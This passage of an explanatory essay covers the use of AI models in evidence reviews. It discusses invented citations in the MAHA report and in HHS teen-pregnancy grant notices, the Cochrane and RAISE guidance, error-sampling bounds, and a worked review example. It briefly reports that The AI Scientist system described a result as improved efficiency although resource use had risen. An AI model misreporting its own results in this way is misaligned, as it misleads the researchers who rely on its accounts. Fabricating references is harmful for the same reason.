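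Leavitt called the problems "formatting issues" and said they did not negate the substance of the report. The first description is wrong, because some of the cited studies did not exist. She could be right about the substance of some claims, since a claim can be true even if its citation is false, and the report cited hundreds of other studies. But readers could no longer rely on its references to judge which claims had support. According to CIDRAP's *MAHA report on chronic disease in US kids includes fake citations*, the head of the American Public Health Association said the report could not be used for any policymaking.

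On the day the story appeared, the White House published a new version of the report with all seven references replaced. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) explains that two of the replacements were real studies by the researchers credited with the invented ones, and five were completely different. If a claim had been based on a source, learning that the source didn't exist should have led officials to reconsider the claim. Finding substitutes within hours suggests that they had made the claims before looking for sources. EHN's *White House quietly updates MAHA report that included non-existent study citations* adds that it was unclear whether the new references supported the claims.

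The corrections also introduced new errors, according to The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report*. Journalists found two more nonexistent papers and 21 dead links. Officials noted their first changes in the report but not their later ones, so someone who had cited the original version could no longer easily find out what had changed. They also removed the "oaicite" markers, which were the clearest evidence of AI use.

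South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists reported that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated (George, 2026, *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*). Withdrawing a draft takes longer than replacing its footnotes, but it gives officials a chance to reconsider its claims as well.

### The teen pregnancy ruling

In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services changed the rules for grants to reduce teenage pregnancy. Some people have long favoured teaching abstinence, while others want programmes that also cover contraception. The new rules required programmes to include abstinence education and "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how a healthy body functions.

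The funding notices cited seven articles in support of body literacy. A lawyer for the organisations that sued the department checked them and could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be entirely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of real articles, but those articles had appeared in different journals.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the real articles didn't support the department's claims either. Correcting the journal names would therefore not have been enough to fix these references. One article was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, but the department had cited it on how adolescents make sexual decisions. Another reviewed family planning methods based on tracking fertility, and the department had cited it for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more likely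 to remain abstinent.

On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the new policy. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) described citations to works that don't exist or don't support the claim as "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was drawing an inference from the pattern of errors and did not find that anyone had used AI. The evidence that AI was used is therefore weaker here than for the MAHA report, where journalists found a marker from a particular company's software.

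The false citations mattered because Congress had reserved three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation had already proved effective. Yet the department acknowledged in its notice a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy, and the judge had seen no evidence of an existing pregnancy prevention programme built around it. Even seven accurate references on body literacy in general would not have met the requirement, because they would not have identified an existing programme to repeat.

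Cooper identified many problems besides the citations. He found that the rules were probably too vague to follow, that the department had ignored evidence against teaching only abstinence, and that it had not acknowledged how much its policy had changed. He would probably have blocked the policy even if every reference had been real.

The ruling also does not settle the science on abstinence education. Cooper relied on the plaintiffs' evidence, which the government had not contested at this early stage, and he noted that abstinence education might suit some age groups or communities.

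The government's lawyers argued that the lawsuit was premature because the department had not yet awarded any new grants, according to Education Week (2026). They also argued that the department was free to change its priorities, and that an emergency hearing left no time to discuss the merits fully. In court, they said that not every programme would have to cover abstinence or body literacy, but Cooper replied that the notices required it. By his account, their response on the merits did not defend the citations.

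According to K-12 Dive, Cooper's order lasts only until a final ruling and did not restore the existing grants, nearly all of which the department had terminated. Crosscheck reports that the government had not appealed by 1 September.

Crosscheck's article itself contains errors that a reader could pass on. It states that a judge "found" that the department built its policy on citations that do not exist, but Cooper wrote that the studies "appear" not to exist or not to support the claims. It also attributes a quotation about the grant programme to the D.C. Circuit, but Cooper's opinion shows that it came from the Ninth Circuit. Both mistakes are easy to find in the opinion, which the article cites.

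## How should the work be divided and checked?

Researchers should give a model the tasks whose results they can easily check against a source. They should weigh the evidence themselves and write down their reasons so others can inspect them. Cochrane and its partner organisations allow AI under broadly these conditions, although the field has not agreed how accurate a tool must be. The evidence for most individual safeguards is indirect, because it comes from related tasks such as judging single claims.

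### When delegating saves time

Delegating a task saves time only if checking the result is quicker than doing the task. Suppose a task takes D minutes to do and C minutes to check, and the model gets a share e of the results wrong, which the researcher then has to redo. Delegation saves time if

C + e × D < D

Finding a sample size in a paper might take a researcher five minutes, while checking a model's answer against a highlighted quotation might take 30 seconds. If the model gets 7% of such values wrong, which is about otto-SR's error rate, checking every value and redoing the wrong ones takes an average of 51 seconds per value. But checking a model's conclusion about 40 conflicting studies takes about as long as reaching one, so the model saves time on that task only if the researcher skips the check.

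Weighing the evidence is also the stage where other people most need to see the reasons. A critic can dispute a specific reason, such as "this study counts for more because it followed the same teenagers for two years", much more easily than an overall verdict, such as "the evidence is mixed but leans towards harm", whether a person or a model wrote it. A model can suggest reasons, as long as the researchers write down the ones they accept and can defend them.

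One objection is that people who stop reading papers may lose the ability to judge them. Schwartz caught Claude's mistakes in physics because he knew the subject. A researcher who has only ever confirmed highlighted passages may not notice that an important passage is missing. This is plausible, but the experiments Messeri and Crockett cite show people overestimating what they know, rather than losing the ability to judge papers.

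The usual reply is that models find sources that people miss. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that a person who screens abstracts alone has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, a joint statement by Cochrane and three partners, that AI could reduce this risk as a second reviewer. If there were 40 relevant studies, the person would miss about five. If a model missed 3% and its mistakes were unrelated to the person's, the two together would probably miss none. If the model missed only studies that the person also missed, they would still miss about one.

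The reply doesn't really answer the objection, because finding more studies doesn't help preserve anyone's judgement. But researchers can use a model to widen the search and still read in full the studies that the dispute depends on.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

Cochrane's partners in the statement are the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. All four support RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), three guidance papers by more than 30 researchers. The first version appeared in September 2024, and the team has revised it several times since.

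Under the joint statement, reviewers who use AI must

- take responsibility for the whole review, including the decision to use AI
- show that the tool will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review
- describe the planned use in the protocol, with the tool's name, version, date and purpose
- report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, for example about which studies are eligible or how strong the evidence is
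- keep the work under human oversight.

Flemyng and colleagues say that reviewers generally don't need to report help with spelling, grammar or structure. This exemption may be too generous. Topaz got an invented reference from a tool he was using for grammar and formatting, and writing assistants made people's opinions seem more extreme when asked only to improve a paragraph.

Flemyng and colleagues ask tool makers to publish a description of how the tool works, full reports of its training and testing, and its limitations and likely biases. Cochrane adds that each AI function in a tool needs its own assessment, so good results for screening don't justify using the same product for extraction. The four organisations can't force companies to comply, but Flemyng reports in *Right tool, right job* that some developers published missing information after Cochrane asked for it.

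The third RAISE paper grades uses of AI on five levels, from acceptable to not acceptable. The current recommendation for every tool that relies on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations". Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, an April 2026 talk for the National Academies, explain the two main ways to mitigate the risks. In verification, a person checks whether the model's outputs are right, which suits search queries and draft text. In validation, the team tests the tool on part of its own review and uses it for the rest if it performs well enough, which suits screening, extraction and appraisal.

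Reviewers should also consider rejecting some tools outright. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, list several reasons to do so, including that the tool has no published test in a relevant field, that nobody can audit its outputs, or that the only evidence for it comes from its developer. The last reason, applied strictly, would rule out many current tools. They also ask whether the team has the skills to use the tool reliably, which partly addresses the worry about lost judgement.

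Thomas and Hair's slides include the warning "Summarisation is not synthesis". Nested Knowledge, a company that sells review software, expands on this in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, stressing that the document is its own reading of RAISE. On that reading, reviewers shouldn't use a model to synthesise results across studies, because summarising text doesn't involve checking whether the studies can validly be combined or testing how robust the result is. They may use it to write analysis code if they document the code and know enough to review it. This seems the right place to draw the line, because someone else can rerun the code, which they can't do with a conclusion the model gives in prose.

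Flemyng says the field has no agreed threshold for how well a tool must perform. Cochrane has therefore set its own minimum and target for CESAR, a project that will test AI tools in roughly 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. The project will drop a tool if its measured performance is below the minimum, or if even an optimistic reading of the results falls short of the target.

| Measure | Minimum | Target |
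|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies kept in screening | 80% | 95% |
| Irrelevant studies rejected at full text | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity of data extraction | 92% | 97% |
| Major errors in extraction | no more than 3% | no more than 2% |

These limits came from a survey, the RAISE guidance and expert advice, so they reflect what reviewers consider tolerable. A contested question may need stricter limits, since a few wrong values can change which side the average supports. Nested Knowledge has an interest in the outcome because its product is one of the two Cochrane chose to test.

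### Writing down the view and the plan first

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting the data. Preregistered studies in psychology and related fields tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. This fits the idea that preregistration reduces selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

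The paper also simulated how far undisclosed choices can move a result in research involving language models. It tested 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings for anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

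The paper proposes a template that asks for the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, and how many prompts and models the researcher tried before choosing. The template is meant for experiments on AI agents, so it applies to reviews only by analogy. But a reviewer can reword a screening prompt until it keeps the studies they prefer just as easily as an experimenter can reword a prompt until it gives the result they prefer.

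A plan for a review should also cover how the team will treat several papers from one dataset and which analysis is the main one. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs appeared after the first round, so committing to a main analysis at the start would probably have prevented much of it, though they didn't test this.

Unlike experimenters, reviewers usually know many of the results before they write the plan. They could choose eligibility criteria that exclude a study they dislike and register those criteria in good faith. It helps if each reviewer also records their current view, the studies it rests on and what would change it, so that readers can see whether the plan happens to favour that view.

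### Asking for the strongest case on each side

A researcher can ask a model for the strongest case on each side of a dispute, using a separate session for each. In a single session, the first case would become part of the model's input and could shape the second. Both sessions should get the same studies, so that differences in search results don't affect the comparison.

The closest experiment put the two sides in one conversation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true or false, from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was about whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones.

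In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with access to relevant sources, and the participant could question both. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Each condition had 448 sessions. Participants judged the claim before and after the conversation.

| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after single adviser |
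|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Participants with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate (8.6% of debates) than with the adviser (22.9% of sessions). For sceptical participants, the final gap of 4.7 points between debate and the adviser was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups in how much debate helped was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

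The adviser was a weak competitor to debate because it was designed to be wrong often. Rahman and colleagues' breakdown implies that participants ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the true answer and in 37% when it argued for the false one. If people responded the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would match debate, and a better one would beat it. But nobody can measure how often an adviser is right on a disputed question, and hearing both sides gives some protection if it is wrong.

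The experiment also had no group that only read the sources, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the evidence rather than from the argument. Every claim had a known answer, which a contested question lacks. Debate helped members of the public find that answer more often, but it risks false balance because both sides get equal time.

### When the models agree with one another

Comparing several models catches mistakes only if the models make different ones. Suppose five models are each wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they all make the same errors. In the second case, a researcher who sees five identical answers will feel much surer than they should.

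van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, provide a clear case of shared error. They had five models apply a 21-item checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. The checklist assesses how well researchers report analyses that sort people into groups by how they change over time. The models were GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Magistral Small and two versions of Qwen3, from four companies.

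For one item, AI models and human experts judged whether a paper included a plot for each statistical model the researchers had fitted. The AI models often answered yes after finding a single plot, whereas the experts required one for each statistical model. On average, the AI models matched the experts on about 10% of the papers, so a majority vote would have contradicted the experts on at least five papers in six. Agreement between AI models would have been good evidence of a shared misreading here, even though in Naser's audit it was good evidence that a reference existed.

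The disagreement was still useful because it showed where the checklist was unclear. Another item asked whether papers reported the number of people in each group "for all models tested". The AI models marked this "yes" if a paper gave the numbers for only some of the models it tested. van der Kuil and colleagues split the item into two questions, one about the final model and one about all of them. They also reworded other vague items, consulted eight experts and dropped four items. Chance-corrected agreement among the five AI models and the human rater rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

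Dropping the items with persistent problems must account for some of that rise. They also found similar agreement on two other collections of studies, but they scored those only with the new checklist, so only the first collection allows a comparison. Agreement on the overall scores didn't always improve when agreement on the items did. The correlation between GPT-5-mini's ranking of the 38 studies and the human ranking fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

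They also did not test whether human reviewers agree more with one another under the new wording, which would matter most in a dispute. A team can look for unclear criteria in the same way, but it should do so on a few pilot studies and settle the wording before scoring the rest. Otherwise it could change a criterion because of how it affects a particular study's score.

### Linking every claim to a passage

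A list of references at the end of a paragraph doesn't show which source supports which sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that every important claim in an AI-written report should link to the specific evidence behind it. It proposes judging systems on how many claims have such a link, whether the evidence supports the claim, whether conflicting evidence is visible, and how much effort an audit takes.

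A log of an agent's actions might show that it opened 40 papers, but not which of them led it to a particular conclusion or whether it read them correctly. Search software often matches passages by topic, so searching for the claim that a treatment relieves a symptom will return papers that mention both, including those that found no benefit.

Rasheed and colleagues also explain why a second AI agent is a limited check. It usually works from the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report, so it can confirm that the report is consistent with that evidence but may miss an earlier mistake. They describe a project in which The AI Scientist, an automated research system, tried to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did resource use, and the manuscript still presented the result as improved efficiency. Linking that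 claim to the resource figures would have exposed the problem.

Their standard is a proposal, and they report no experiment showing that it improves reviews. The best evidence for the general idea is the trial in which law students worked faster and more accurately with quotations they could check. For a contested question, each entry in the trail should record whether the passage supports, contradicts or qualifies the claim. Even a complete trail won't include a study that nobody found, so the team also needs a list of the studies it excluded, with reasons.

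### How many values to check

If a model extracts hundreds of values, a random sample can limit how many of them are likely to be wrong. Suppose the true error rate is p. The chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and 60 checks, this is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

A clean sample of 60 would therefore be unlikely if 5% or more of the values were wrong. The exact upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which a clean sample has a 5% chance:

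upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 checks, this is 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same answer.

| Random checks, no errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The bound is an upper limit on the error rate. The table may contain no errors, but the sample can't rule out a rate just under 5%. One error among the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%. Meeting CESAR's 2% target for major errors at this level of confidence would take 149 checks without a major error.

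The calculation assumes that the checks are random and that the checker catches every error in the sample. Sixty values from the first six papers don't count as 60 independent checks, because a model that misreads one table may get every value from it wrong. If the checker catches only 60% of errors, a sample with no detected errors is compatible with a true error rate of about 8%. The checker should also find each value in the paper itself, since a quotation can be accurate and still come from the wrong table.

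### A review of 40 conflicting studies

Suppose two reviewers, Anna and Ben, want to know whether heavier social media use makes teenagers more depressed. All the numbers in this example are invented. Anna thinks it is 70% likely and Ben thinks 30%, and both write down their estimates and reasons before consulting a model. They then divide the work like this.

| Step | Who does it | What they check |
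|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | Anna and Ben | Whether both accept the criteria before seeing the results |
| Search | A librarian, with extra search terms and studies from a model | Whether the search finds 12 studies that the two camps already cite |
| Screening | Anna and a model, separately | Ben decides every disagreement |
| Extraction | A model, with a quotation for each value | All 40 main effect sizes and 60 random values from the rest |
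| Shared data | A model lists each study's dataset | Ben reads the methods sections of studies that may overlap |
| Appraisal | Anna and Ben, with a model as third rater | Unclear criteria, using five pilot studies |
| Calculation | A model writes code for the planned analysis | Anna reads the code and recalculates one result by hand |
| Case for each side | A model, in two separate sessions | Ben compares every factual claim with its passage |
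| Weighing and conclusion | Anna and Ben | Whether each reason refers to particular studies |
| References | Anna, helped by an automatic checker | Whether every source exists, supports its claim and still stands |

The search returns 1,000 records. Anna and the model both reject 930 of them, and 40 of the others are eligible. Sampling the rejected records would be a poor check. If Ben looked at 60 of them and found nothing relevant, the upper bound on missed studies would still be 4.9% of 930, or about 45, which is more than the 40 in the review. Finding all 12 known studies is more informative, but it shows only that the search and screening probably catch more than 78% of studies like those. Well-known studies are also easier to find, so the team also checks the reference lists of the included papers.

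The model extracts ten values from each study, or 400 in total. Anna checks all 40 main effect sizes because errors there matter most. In two studies, the model has reversed the effect because higher scores on the questionnaire meant better mood. She corrects them and rechecks every study that used a similar scale. Ben checks a random 60 of the other 360 values and finds no errors, so probably no more than 18 of the 360 are wrong. At two minutes per value, the 100 checks take a little over three hours.

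The 40 papers use only 28 datasets, and nine of the papers analyse the same national survey. As planned, the main analysis takes one estimate from each dataset. In the 19 datasets that measured social media use and depression only once, the average correlation between them is 0.12. In the nine that followed the same teenagers over time, the correlation between earlier use and later depression is only 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07).

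Anna and Ben then read the case each session produced. The case for harm includes three studies in which girls were affected more than boys. Ben opens them and finds that one measured video gaming, so he removes it. The case against harm includes the claim that teenagers' estimates of their own screen time are too inaccurate to trust. Anna points out that random inaccuracy would normally make a real link look weaker, which helps the case for harm. Ben replies that depressed teenagers may overestimate their use, which would make the link look stronger. They look for studies that compared teenagers' estimates with phone records and find two, with conflicting results.

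Anna and Ben read in full the nine studies that followed teenagers over time, because the dispute depends on them, and write the conclusion themselves. They conclude that heavier users report more depression, but that the evidence that heavier use comes first is weak. Anna now puts the probability at 55% and Ben at 35%. They still disagree about whether studies that measured teenagers a year apart could detect an effect lasting only a few weeks, so they include both positions in the review, with the passages that support each. They also describe the kind of study that could settle the question, one that measures use from phone records and mood every week.
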